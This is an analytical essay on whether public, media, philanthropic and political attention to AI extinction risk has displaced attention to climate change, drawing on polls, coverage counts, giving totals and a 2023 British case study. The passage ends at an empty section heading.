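AI can push climate change off voters' lists of priorities only if voters put AI on those lists, and until mid-2026 few had. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters that ended on 3 June. Of those surveyed, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues.

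A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did list AI. Even if all of them had dropped climate change to make room for AI, climate change would have lost only about two points.

As with AI, many more Americans see climate change as an extinction risk than name it as the country's most important problem. In a 2026 YouGov survey, a quarter of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that climate change would cause human extinction, almost the same share as for AI in Jain's survey. But when Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem, no more than 1% named the environment, pollution or climate change in any of seven recent surveys, and no more than 1% named advances in computers and technology. Poor government was the most common non-economic answer, at 25% to 30%. Because so few people name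 climate change, concern about AI could barely lower that share.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper on how to turn concern about AI into political pressure, likewise notes that people broadly support strict AI regulation but rank AI low among public issues. These figures could change quickly, since alarm about AI grew during the summer and autumn of 2026. If AI becomes a top issue for many voters, other issues will almost automatically lose ground in polls that limit how many issues people can choose.

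### Data centres as a route to crowding in

Concern about AI could also increase concern about the climate because of the electricity AI uses. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), a survey of 3,154 adults, found that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's impact on the environment in September 2025. Forty-one percent were very or extremely concerned, compared with 29% each for meat production and cryptocurrency and 23% for air travel.

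In a March 2026 survey, Americans worried about as much about AI data centres' environmental impact as about climate change, with 46% worrying a great deal about the first and 44% about the second (Gallup, 2026). Gallup also found that 71% opposed building a data centre in their area, 48% of them strongly.

People angry about a local data centre may ask where its electricity comes from, and so become interested in emissions. Climate groups might find new allies this way, especially among people who ignore their other campaigns. In Gallup's survey, 27% of Republicans worried a great deal about data centres, more than four times the share who worried that much about climate change.

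Judging by the same figures, the connection also seems weak so far. Republican worry about climate change fell to its lowest recorded level, whereas it should have begun to rise if worry about data centres readily spread to the climate. Many people may object to data centres because of noise, water use or higher electricity bills, without thinking about global warming. Concern could also spread this way without fear of catastrophe, since a person can oppose a data centre while finding the idea of extinction by AI absurd.

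## Whether AI has taken climate's place in the news

If AI is drawing attention away from climate change, the effect should be easiest to see in the news, where space and airtime are limited. News websites can always add another article, but they still have to pay someone to write it.

### How issues compete for space

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk described newspapers, television, legislatures and foundations as "public arenas" with limited carrying capacity, such as columns of print, minutes of airtime or hours of staff time. There are far more problems than the arenas can hold, so the number that become prominent depends on the space available rather than on how much harm the problems do. Problems gain space through drama and novelty and lose it through repetition. A problem that succeeds in one arena can also spread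 to others, for instance when legislators take up something they have seen in the news. Hilgartner and Bosk did not test their theory statistically, but by its criteria AI catastrophe competes strongly because it is dramatic and fairly new, while editors have run stories about global warming for decades.

Jian-Hua Zhu tested a stricter version in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992). Zhu proposed a zero-sum theory of agenda-setting, the influence of news coverage on which issues the public considers important. In this theory, the public agenda has so little room that one issue can rise only if another falls. Zhu compared news coverage with opinion polls over time for three issues in the early 1990s United States: the Gulf War, the recession and the federal budget deficit. The results broadly fitted the theory, as issues gained public attention by drawing it away from one another.

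The closest precedent for climate change is Monika Djerf-Pierre's *The Crowding-Out Effect* (2012), which compared the amount of environmental news with that of news on other subjects over 30 years of Swedish television news. It found that the environment lost airtime to some of those subjects, mainly the economy and war.

AI may not displace climate coverage in the way a war or recession can. More coverage of one subject does not necessarily mean less coverage of a closely related one. In the newspapers that Veríssimo and colleagues studied, climate coverage rose about fivefold while biodiversity kept its small share.

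### How far climate coverage has fallen

The best-known count of climate coverage comes from the Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder, whose researchers search newspapers for "climate change" or "global warming". According to MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025), worldwide coverage fell 14% in 2025 and was 38% below its 2021 peak.

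The fall was steeper in the United States. USC Annenberg's *Temperature Check* (2026), a report on the work of climate communicators, cites Colorado figures showing that coverage in five major newspapers was more than 30% lower in November 2025 than a year earlier. Boykoff, Bruns and colleagues' *United States Newspaper Coverage of Climate Change or Global Warming, 2000-2026* (2026) lists the five as the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times, USA Today and the Los Angeles Times. Together they ran 362 articles that month, not far above the pandemic low of 297 in June 2020, even though Brazil was hosting the annual UN climate conference. The conference usually brings a surge of stories, but the Trump administration sent nobody, which left American reporters with less to write about.

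Climate coverage in British newspapers fell by a similar 34%, compared with 24% worldwide, according to MeCCO's monthly summary *Moral failure and deadly negligence* (2025).

Other organisations have measured climate coverage in different ways. FAIR's *Climate coverage plunges though crisis more dire than ever* (2026) covers 248 American news sites, and Media Matters' *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change* (2026) covers television, where climate segments fell from 771 minutes in 2024 to 505 in 2025. The environmental magazine Grist counted articles in the New York Times.

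| Source | What it counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeCCO | Newspaper articles worldwide | 2024 to 2025 | −14% |
| USC Annenberg | Mentions in the Factiva news database | 2024 to 2025 | −27% |
| FAIR | Stories on US news sites | 2024 to 2025 | −32% |
| Media Matters | Minutes on US broadcast television | 2024 to 2025 | −35% |
| FAIR | Share of all stories on US news sites | 2021 to 2025 | −46% |
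| Grist | Monthly articles in the New York Times | October 2021 to January 2026 | −66% |

The last row exaggerates the trend, because October 2021 was just before the Glasgow climate conference. Chris Mooney (2025), in *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, described other weaknesses in the Colorado data. The counts do not adjust for the total number of articles, so a shrinking newspaper will seem to be losing interest in climate change even if the subject's share of its articles stays the same. They also miss stories that use other words, such as British articles about the "Net Zero" target. This problem may be growing, since climate communicators told USC Annenberg that they increasingly avoid both phrases MeCCO searches for. The communication researcher Mike Schäfer told Mooney that he would not overestimate the decline, because coverage was still higher than before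 2020.

FAIR found that the phrase "climate change" appeared in 2.4% of online stories in 2021 and 1.3% in 2025. Because these figures are shares of stories, shrinking newsrooms cannot be the whole explanation for the decline.

Climate coverage began 2026 far below the previous year's level and then recovered. It was just under 32% lower in the first half of the year, according to MeCCO's *It reads like satire* (2026). The year-on-year gap narrowed to 9% in July, according to MeCCO's *Uncharted territory* (2026), and to 2% in August, according to MeCCO's *Windfall war profits* (2026). The early gap was wide partly because the Los Angeles fires and President Trump's return to office had pushed up coverage in January 2025. But coverage also grew during 2026, rising 8% worldwide in May and 14% in June, when a heatwave broke records in Europe. After the floods in Nepal and Tibet in late August,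 Covering Climate Now's *Is Nepal a Turning Point in Climate Coverage?* (2026) suggested that coverage "may at last be turning a corner", because more outlets were connecting a disaster to climate change.

### The reasons journalists and researchers give

Newsroom cuts are the most concrete explanation. CBS News laid off almost its entire climate team in October 2025, and the Washington Post laid off about 300 journalists in February 2026, including 13 who covered climate and the environment. But the Post's cuts came three months after the low count of November 2025, which limits how much the layoffs can explain. The layoffs may also partly result from falling interest in the subject, if managers cut the desks they considered least important.

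In CU Boulder Today's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026), Max Boykoff, who leads MeCCO, attributed the decline partly to newsroom cuts, political and economic pressures, editors' sense that readers are tired of the subject, and journalists' reluctance to link disasters to a politicised science. He also said that there is "finite news space for competing stories" and that the Trump administration had flooded it. Boykoff therefore accepts the theory behind crowding out, but names Trump rather than AI as the competitor.

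Other accounts give similar explanations. Mooney suggested the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, the 2024 American election and Trump's second term as possible causes. Covering Climate Now's *A Burning House A Quiet Media A Silence Majority* (2026), based partly on conversations with journalists, blames a "relentless firehose" of news on other topics that audiences understandably wanted. A Guardian article quoted in MeCCO's June summary names the Iran war and inflation.

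AI is nearly absent from these explanations too. MeCCO's annual review mentions "new algorithmic AI" once in passing, among the things competing for people's attention. But journalists are less likely to notice a subject that gains a little space every month than a war that takes over the front page.

### How much of the news is about AI catastrophe

AI now receives much more coverage than climate change. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon (2026) searched stories published by more than 1,600 English-language news outlets from January 2025 to June 2026. About 10% of stories mentioned AI and about 2% mentioned climate change.

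Most of these AI stories are not about extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract the harms described in 42,853 articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Only 16,312 of the articles, or 38%, described any harm. Existential risks made up 6.7% of the harms in North American coverage and 9.0% in European coverage, far behind social harms such as misinformation and lost jobs.

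The articles mentioned 47,731 harms. If 9% of them were existential and each came from a different article, about 4,300 articles, or one in ten, mentioned an existential risk. If the same proportion held in 2025 and 2026, AI catastrophe would appear in at most about 1% of all news stories, half as many as climate change. The true figure was probably lower at first, because one article can list several existential harms, but it may have risen as alarm about AI grew during 2026.

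Two other studies examined news coverage of AI after ChatGPT made it a major subject. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that the number of Swedish articles about AI rose sharply from January 2023. Articles about short-term risks increased most and those about long-term risks increased more modestly, but most articles made no argument about risk. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT's release, and that the language of warning became up to three times as common. Such language can refer to data leaks as well as the end of humanity, so the increase is weak evidence of more coverage of catastrophe.

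The size of AI coverage also limits how much it could have taken from climate change. Suppose AI went from no coverage in 2021 to 10% of the news in 2025 and took space from every other subject in proportion. In FAIR's figures, climate change would have fallen from 2.4% to

*2.4% × (1 − 0.10) = 2.16%*

That is a loss of 0.24 points, about a fifth of the actual fall of 1.1 points. If AI catastrophe alone had gone from nothing to 1% of the news, climate change's share would have fallen by 0.024 points, about a fiftieth of the actual fall. Both figures are high estimates of AI's effect, because AI had some coverage in 2021 and many of the stories Simon counted may mention it only briefly.

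The loss would be larger if AI stories mainly replaced climate stories. But even if every story about AI catastrophe had replaced a climate story, that would not quite explain the whole fall of 1.1 points.

### What the timing can show

The decline in climate coverage began too early for AI to have started it. In the American outlets that MeCCO monitors, coverage peaked in 2021 and fell steeply the next year, according to the German broadcaster DW. ChatGPT didn't come out until the end of November 2022. Worldwide, coverage stayed high for longer. In 2023, when the idea of extinction from AI went mainstream, climate coverage was still the third-highest since MeCCO's worldwide count began in 2004, behind 2021 and 2022.

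The Factiva figures differ and are easier to reconcile with the distraction argument. USC Annenberg found that mentions of climate change kept rising until 2024 and fell only in 2025. The two sources search different collections of publications, and a database's totals can rise simply because it adds publications. If Factiva is still the better guide, the whole decline came in a year when AI coverage surged.

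The year 2025 is the hardest to interpret. If the sites FAIR counted published about as many stories in 2025 as in 2024, climate change's share was about 1.9% in 2024, so more than half of the fall since 2021 came in 2025. Trump returned to office that January and began reversing climate policy. AI and Trump both took up more of the news than before, and annual totals cannot show which of them replaced the missing climate stories.

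Even if climate's share of the news fell exactly as AI's rose, that would be weak evidence that AI had displaced it. Shares of the news add up to 100%, so many subjects' shares will fall as AI's rises. Also, if coverage of one subject rises steadily over several years while coverage of another falls, the two will show a strong negative correlation, whatever the cause. For example, AI coverage since September 2022 would show a strong negative correlation with coverage of the Queen's death.

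Short surges of AI news would be more informative, as they would be for public concern. Researchers could check whether the same outlets published fewer climate stories in the week of the extinction statement than in similar weeks. If the outlets did, and the missing stories did not appear later, AI would be the likely cause. Studies of climate tweets during surges of COVID-19 cases used a similar approach. Simon's totals cover an 18-month period, so they can't be used for this test, but daily counts from the same database could be.

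The summer of 2026 is a rough test, because climate coverage climbed back almost to its level of the previous August while alarm about AI was growing. AI evidently did not stop editors from returning to climate when there were heatwaves and floods to report. But they might have covered it even more without so much AI news, particularly since the disasters of 2026 were severe.

### What audiences noticed

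Surveys can measure whether people saw climate news, which article counts do not. The Reuters Institute's *Climate change and news audiences report 2025* is based on surveys of about 1,000 internet users in each of eight countries: Brazil, France, Germany, India, Japan, Pakistan, Britain and the United States. The share who had come across climate news in the past week fell from 55% in 2023 to 47% in 2025. Between 2022 and 2025, it fell by 15 percentage points in France, 11 in the United States and 7 in Britain, but held steady in Brazil, India and Pakistan.

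Nearly all of the decline came from television, where the share of people getting climate news fell from 31% to 25% between 2022 and 2025. The decline was concentrated among older people, who watch the most television news. Weekly use of climate news fell from 72% to 62% among people over 55 and did not change among those under 45.

Interest in climate news remained high and mostly stable, with modest falls in France and Germany. Overall news use also held steady, with around 90% of people using news each week. The Reuters Institute therefore suspects that people saw less climate news partly because broadcasters supplied less of it, which fits the American television figures. If audiences had lost interest in the climate because of AI, their stated interest should have fallen too. The survey doesn't show whether broadcasters gave the airtime to AI, Trump or something else.

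### AI at Climate Week

AI was a prominent topic at New York Climate Week in September 2026, an annual gathering of investors, officials and campaigners held during the UN General Assembly. The Associated Press's *Climate Week Talks Balance Hope For Clean Energy Against Uncertainty Over AI* (2026) described a paradox facing delegates, that AI and its data centres could both worsen environmental problems and help solve them.

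Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that much of the talk was about energy. Emissions at Microsoft, Google and Meta had risen, largely because of data centres, and new gas plants built to supply these centres could run for decades. But Evelyn Wang, who leads MIT's work on energy and climate, said AI could speed up the search for new catalysts, and technology companies had signed deals with nuclear, geothermal, wind and solar firms. Simon Stiell, the UN climate chief, warned AI leaders that they were losing public support and had to show that the benefits outweighed the costs for most people.

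The summary contains nothing about AI catastrophe. AI took up time at a climate event, but the speakers used that time to discuss emissions and clean energy, so much of the attention stayed on climate.

This supports a possible reply to the fear of displacement, which is that climate coverage has partly moved into stories with AI in the headline. An article about a data centre's gas turbines is about climate change even if it never mentions it. MeCCO's researchers seem to agree, since their review of the month's climate coverage, *The climate crisis intensifies* (2025), includes a story about AI data centres and electricity bills.

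But such stories cannot offset much of the decline. Any article containing the words "climate change" is already in the climate totals, whatever its headline, and the totals still fell. Simon also found that only about 0.05% of stories mentioned both AI and climate change. That is a quarter of the roughly 0.2% (10% × 2%) expected if the two subjects appeared independently, so stories about AI are evidently less likely than others to mention climate change.

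Some articles about data centres discuss emissions or power stations without using the phrase "climate change", and Simon's search would miss them. Even if there were ten times as many of these articles as he found, they would make up 0.5% of the news, less than half the fall in climate change's share on the American sites between 2021 and 2025.

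## Whether donors have moved money from climate to AI risk

Donations are better recorded than worry or attention, but the records do not show what donors would otherwise have done with the money. Economists have studied this problem using disasters, which suddenly give people a new reason to donate.

### What disasters do to other charities

*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022) examined how people's donations in Britain changed after major fundraising appeals. Donations to the charities making the appeal rose and did not fall below normal afterwards. Donations to other charities also rose at first and then fell, apparently because people made some of their usual gifts early. An earlier version of the study covered six appeals for international disasters between June 2009 and July 2014. *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (Deryugina and Marx, 2020) reports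 that those appeals had no net effect on other charities over 20 weeks. A climate charity that looked only at its income in the later weeks would have wrongly concluded that the disaster had cost it money.

Even so, Scharf and her co-authors do not think donors treat each charity separately. In their model, this pattern can arise only if the satisfaction of giving to one charity can partly replace the satisfaction of giving to another.

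Deryugina and Marx studied how deadly tornadoes in the United States affected charitable giving. Between 2002 and 2017, 327 tornadoes killed at least one person, and they killed four on average. Using tax data from about 27,000 postal areas, Deryugina and Marx looked at people who lived in the same state as a deadly tornado but more than 20 miles from its path. These people had a new reason to give but had usually suffered no damage themselves. Each death raised their total donations to all charities by about $2.2 million (95% confidence interval roughly $0.1 million to $4.3 million).

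If people had only moved gifts from one charity to another, the total would not have risen. But some displacement could still have occurred. If *G* is the amount people gave because of the tornado and *d* is the share of it that they took from other charities, then

*change in total donations = G × (1 − d)*

A $2.2 million rise in donations could mean that tornado relief gained $2.2 million and other causes lost nothing, or that relief gained $4.4 million, half of it taken from other causes. To check for such losses, Deryugina and Marx also looked at the tax returns of charities based in the areas where donations had risen, and found no significant fall in their income. In an earlier draft, they had ruled out a displacement rate above 16%. But the tax returns of local charities don't show gifts to organisations in other states, and a national climate group is likely to have its headquarters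 outside the donor's state.

Laboratory experiments find displacement more often. For example, Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* that telling participants about the importance of charitable giving increased their donations to charities and reduced their political donations. In experiments like this, participants typically divide a sum of money from the experimenter, so they cannot give more to one cause by eating out less, as a household can.

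A large foundation has a fixed yearly budget, so it may behave more like the participants in the laboratory than the households in the tornado study. The tornado data lean towards wealthy donors, because they cover only the 30% or so of households that itemise their tax deductions, which make about 84% of individuals' donations. But even these households choose how much to give in total. Disaster relief also needs extra money only briefly, whereas AI risk could compete with climate change for decades. The disaster studies are good evidence that households have no fixed pool of donations, but they are a poor guide to what foundations do.

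### How much climate giving AI safety could have taken

Foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024 to efforts to limit climate change, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026). This was about 2.1% of the world's charitable giving, and the first time the share had passed 2%. Earlier estimates were $7.8 billion to $12.8 billion for 2022 (Beasley, *Climate philanthropy report shows disappointing lack of funding*, 2023) and $9.3 billion to $15.8 billion for 2023 (ClimateWorks, *Funding trends 2024*, 2024).

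Climate giving was flat between 2021 and 2022, before extinction from AI became a mainstream subject, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Climate Giving Flatlined in 2022, but Foundation Giving Rose Slightly* (2023). It then grew by about a fifth in each of the next two years. We would expect the reverse if AI risk had drawn large sums away from climate change.

Donors give much less to AI safety than to climate. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $566 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough because some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another, and $1 billion of the 2026 total is Coefficient Giving's budget for catastrophic risks of all kinds. An independent estimate, in Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), is similar. It put climate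 philanthropy in 2023 at about 20 times AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies that AI safety received between $450 million and $750 million.

These totals set a rough upper limit on displacement. Suppose every dollar for AI safety would otherwise have gone to climate work. If *A* is AI safety giving and *C* is the climate giving that remains, then the share of climate giving lost is

*A / (C + A)*

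| AI safety giving | Share lost, counting all climate donors | Share lost, counting only foundations |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: $566 million | 3.0% to 4.6% | 8.6% |
| 2026, expected: $1.85 billion | 9.1% to 13.7% | 23.6% |

The table uses 2024 climate giving throughout because there are no later totals. The last column compares AI safety giving with the $6 billion that foundations gave to climate work that year, according to *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026).

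The true loss must be far smaller than these limits, because many AI safety donors would never have given the money to climate groups. Between 2022 and 2024, annual climate giving grew by between $3.9 billion and $5.6 billion, depending on which end of the estimates one compares. That increase is at least six times all the money Manifund counted for AI safety in 2025. The calculation could understate the loss only if concern about AI led donors to stop giving to climate groups without giving the money to AI safety instead, for example because they had lost hope in the future.

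But the limit for 2026 is no longer trivial, at about three times the limit for 2025. A loss of a quarter of that would be between 2% and 4% of all climate giving, or about 6% of foundations' climate giving. Menon and Dooley report early signs that climate giving held firm or rose in 2025. Nobody has a total yet for 2026, when AI safety giving was due to triple.

### Funders active in both areas

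Individual funders' decisions can show a shift before the totals do. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, is the clearest case of a funder offering both causes. It runs a climate fund and a fund for global catastrophic risks, including unsafe AI, so its donors could easily switch between them. According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing climate damage*, the climate fund received $55 million in 2025 and disbursed $38.8 million, with at least another $40 million planned for 2026.

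An anonymous donor then gave the climate fund $60 million, the third year in a row that the donor had made very large gifts. The fund's income totaled $178 million over six years (Founders Pledge, *$178M Over Six Years*, 2026). These totals show no sign of money moving from climate work to AI, but they depend heavily on one donor. If some of the fund's smaller donors had switched to AI safety, the large gifts would have hidden it.

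Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety and funds about a dozen causes. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Beasley named Coefficient Giving among the funders of ClimateWorks in 2023. When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving said that it expected to continue all the work Good Ventures had been funding, and that Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its giving. That suggests its AI grants have not required cuts elsewhere, although a statement of intent is weaker evidence than a list of grants.

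The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, a large American foundation that funds climate work, has made small grants for AI safety. Its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for meetings where leading scientists discuss how to reduce risks from AI. The first grant came from the foundation's budget for special initiatives and the second from its budget for democracy, rights and governance, so they probably did not take money from climate work.

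Bill Gates is the most prominent donor whose climate giving shrank in one area. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction from AI, so he is the kind of donor the distraction argument is about. His organisation Breakthrough Energy closed its climate programme in March 2025, according to a press report quoted in Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025*. Founders Pledge called the collapse unexpected and gave $3.5 million to a new group, the Innovation Initiative, to continue some of the work on American energy policy.

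That October, Gates published a memo arguing that climate change was serious but "will not lead to humanity's demise", and that donors should pay more attention to health and poverty. *Robust to Risk* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among several "climate reset" pieces that tried to explain why climate action had lost momentum. The memo did not cause the closure, which came seven months earlier, but both may reflect the same change of mind. If Gates's argument moved money away from climate change, he meant it to go to vaccines and better crops for poor people, not to AI safety research. His case does show that a donor can take climate change seriously and still give it lower priority because it is unlikely to cause extinction.

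Governments have also cut back. In April 2026 they pledged $3.9 billion to the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) reports that this was the facility's smallest funding round in 20 years, and also describes American pressure on development banks to do less about the climate.

Private funders have not visibly moved money from climate to AI risk, but this isn't conclusive because philanthropy changes slowly. Ackva and colleagues, who manage the Founders Pledge climate fund, write that money goes to causes that are fashionable or suit donors' identities, and to established organisations that have received it before. Donors' habits would keep money going to climate groups for some years, but those groups could eventually lose funding if AI safety becomes the cause that wealthy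 people want to be known for.

### Effective altruists and new AI fortunes

If AI risk has taken money from climate change anywhere, it is most likely to have done so among effective altruists, who try to work out where a donation will do the most good. Many of them compare the two causes explicitly, and estimates like Toby Ord's favour work on AI risk.

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff) traces AI safety funding to a small group of private donors with ties to transhumanism and to online communities devoted to rational thinking, which effective altruism later influenced. This has changed little since AI became a public issue. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes it as striking that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. Few large sums had come from new converts to the cause,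 who would include any donors who had switched from climate.

Some of these funders have concentrated more on AI. In August 2026 EA Funds, which pools donations from effective altruists, replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. The outgoing managers said the old fund closed partly because of internal friction over certain kinds of grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave 86% of its 2025 grants to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

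Climate groups probably would not have received much of this money if AI had not been an option. If Tallinn's fund had dropped AI and increased everything else in proportion, half of its money would have gone to biosecurity, and climate groups would have competed with every other cause for the rest. Other donors in this movement might have chosen malaria nets or animal welfare.

Tallinn's fund has moved slightly towards climate change. In the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, it added a climate round worth $2 million to $4 million, alongside rounds for animal welfare and human enhancement. Its main round also grew, to about $63 million, roughly double what the fund recommended in 2025. Climate change also has advocates among effective altruists. Giving Green recommends climate charities to them, and the managers of the Founders Pledge fund presented their work at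 a 2026 effective altruism conference in London.

Money for both causes has grown within effective altruism, although the AI total has grown far more. No dataset tracks how the same effective altruist donors divided their giving over several years, so we can't tell how many of them would have become climate donors if there were no AI risk.

The same uncertainty applies on a larger scale to people who have become rich from AI. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of future donations, includes only two sources of new money, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. These fortunes would not exist without the AI boom, so spending them on AI safety takes nothing from climate groups' current income. But earlier technology fortunes have funded climate work. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, set up the Bezos Earth Fund, one of the funders of ClimateWorks. If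 the next generation of technology billionaires gives to AI safety instead, climate groups may miss out on similarly large gifts even if they keep all their existing donors.

### Investment in climate technology

Investors, who expect a return, put more into climate technology than donors give to climate work. Venture investment in climate technology reached $26.1 billion in the first half of 2026, up 55% on a year earlier, according to CTVC's *H1'26 climate tech funding up 55% to $26bn, thanks to data centers* (2026). That six-month total exceeds the highest estimate of climate philanthropy for all of 2024.

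As CTVC's title suggests, much of the increase came from commercial demand for AI. Low-carbon data centres received 34% of the money (about $8.9 billion), of which $6.5 billion went to two companies, DayOne and Nscale. Without data centres, the total would have been about $17.2 billion. Investment in the first half of 2025, including data centres, was about $16.8 billion, so investment in the rest of climate technology may have grown only a little. The number of deals fell by 25% to its lowest in five years.

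Another count, by the data company Net Zero Insights, fell about 5%, from $43.6 billion in the first half of 2025 to $41.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Latitude Media's *How the 2026 climate tech market is shaping up so far* (2026). Net Zero Insights also found fewer and larger deals, with data centres' demand for power driving record growth in that part of the market.

Investment in climate technology has also grown more slowly than venture investment as a whole, so its share of venture capital has probably fallen, even by CTVC's figures. American companies in all industries raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Axios (2026). That was 29% more than in all of 2025, or about two and a half times the 2025 rate.

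Investors buy shares in AI companies in the hope of profit, so none of this is crowding out by concern about AI catastrophe. The boom may help some climate companies and hurt others. Nuclear and geothermal firms have gained from data centres' need for steady power, while investment fell by 61% in companies that capture or manage carbon and by 56% in low-carbon fuels. CTVC attributes the fall in fuel investment to expiring American subsidies and to European buyers waiting for policy reviews in 2027. It also notes that some carbon companies now raise money by selling their future output instead of shares.

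## Whether AI risk uses up climate's political capital

Political capital is harder to measure than donations or news coverage because governments don't publish records of how they use it. Attention to AI risk could reduce the political capital available for climate change in at least four ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Limited resource | How AI risk could take it from climate | Evidence that would reveal it |
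|---|---|---|
| Legislative time | A committee holds hearings on an AI bill and postpones a climate bill | A climate bill that had enough votes but ran out of time |
| Leaders' summits and speeches | A prime minister prepares an AI summit and skips a climate one | Official diaries; the share of speeches on each subject over several years |
| Advocates' staff | A climate group gives its lobbyists AI work | Staff lists, budgets and climate campaigns that the group closed |
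| Places in a party's platform | A candidate drops a climate promise to make room for one on AI | Drafts of the platform; the same candidate's speeches in successive elections |

A full legislative calendar is weak evidence that other issues crowded out a climate bill if the bill had no majority anyway. Skocpol concluded that this was true of the American cap-and-trade bill of 2009. The most convincing records, such as a memo cancelling a climate event to make room for AI, usually stay private for years. Until they are released, researchers have to rely on timing and on the reasons politicians and advocates give.

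Academic work on AI risk offers little help with this question. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 papers on existential risk from AI. They describe critics who think debate about losing control of AI uses up regulatory and other resources, but these critics too are worried about AI's present harms, not climate change.

### Britain in autumn 2023

On 20 September 2023, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced a retreat on climate policy. Six weeks later, his government took the lead on AI risk by holding the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

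Sunak delayed the ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035 and the ban on new oil boilers in homes off the gas grid from 2026 to 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* (2023). He also scrapped planned energy efficiency standards for rented homes. He kept the target of net-zero emissions by 2050 and a rule requiring carmakers to sell a rising share of electric vehicles, and he increased the heat pump grant to £7,500.

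Carbon Brief gives several reasons for the change, and AI is not among them. The Conservatives were far behind in the polls, with an election due within 15 months, and their strategists wanted to attack Labour's promise to spend £28 billion a year on low-carbon jobs and industry. Conservative MPs and newspapers had campaigned against the car and boiler bans. Sunak said he was sparing families "unacceptable costs". None of these motives depended on the planned AI summit.

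Sunak was also cool towards climate diplomacy before AI risk became a mainstream subject. In autumn 2022, soon after taking office and weeks before ChatGPT came out, he planned to skip COP27, that year's UN climate conference, citing "depressing domestic challenges" with the economy. According to the Morning Star, he had just dropped Alok Sharma, who had presided over the previous conference, from the Cabinet. Sunak later changed his mind and went, as *PM statement at COP27* (2022) records.

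The AI summit did take effort. Gill wrote in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, an assessment for the Institute for Government, that the government had arranged it quickly and that the energy involved suggested a prime minister thinking about his legacy. The summit produced an agreement on testing AI models, a permanent AI Safety Institute and an international advisory panel modelled on the UN's climate science panel. None of these was a bill, so the summit probably took up much more of Sunak's and his officials' time than of Parliament's.

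A month later, Sunak (2023), in *PM speech at COP28 climate summit*, told delegates in Dubai that the world was not moving "quickly or effectively enough" on climate change. *Rishi Sunak’s climate policy ‘hypocrisy’ spelt out in watchdog’s COP28 report* (Davenport, 2024) reports that he stayed for half a day. The AI summit had lasted two days, but he was its host, and a host has to do far more than a guest. The year before, with no AI summit to prepare, he had nearly skipped the climate conference.

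Climate advocates attacked the September announcement without blaming AI for it. In *350.org responds to Sunak's bonfire on climate pledges*, the climate campaign group 350.org criticised Sunak for missing a UN climate summit in New York that day, though it also said the organisers had left him off the list of speakers despite British requests. More than 100 organisations and experts did complain to Sunak about the AI summit's focus on speculative risks. They included human rights groups, trade unions and technology organisations, and they wanted more attention to AI's threats "in the here and now", according to FE News' *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*.

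The clearest link between the two events came from Kevin Crane, writing on the left-wing site Counterfire just before the summit. He saw a "glaring, obvious irony" in a government that ignored scientific advice on the climate while posing as the most responsible party on AI, and he accused it of ignoring the energy that AI uses. His only causal claim about the two policies was that climate policy had affected AI policy. He thought Sunak's climate retreat was probably one reason other leaders were reluctant to attend the AI summit, which would mean it reduced goodwill toward the government's AI policy.

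The summit might have made the retreat easier by giving Sunak another way to look responsible about the future. But Gill thought voters were unlikely to notice it much, so it would have helped him little. Leaders could also take up both subjects. That same September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues note. Carbon Brief contrasts her with Sunak, saying she emphasised the benefits of reaching net zero quickly.

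### Why Democrats talk less about climate

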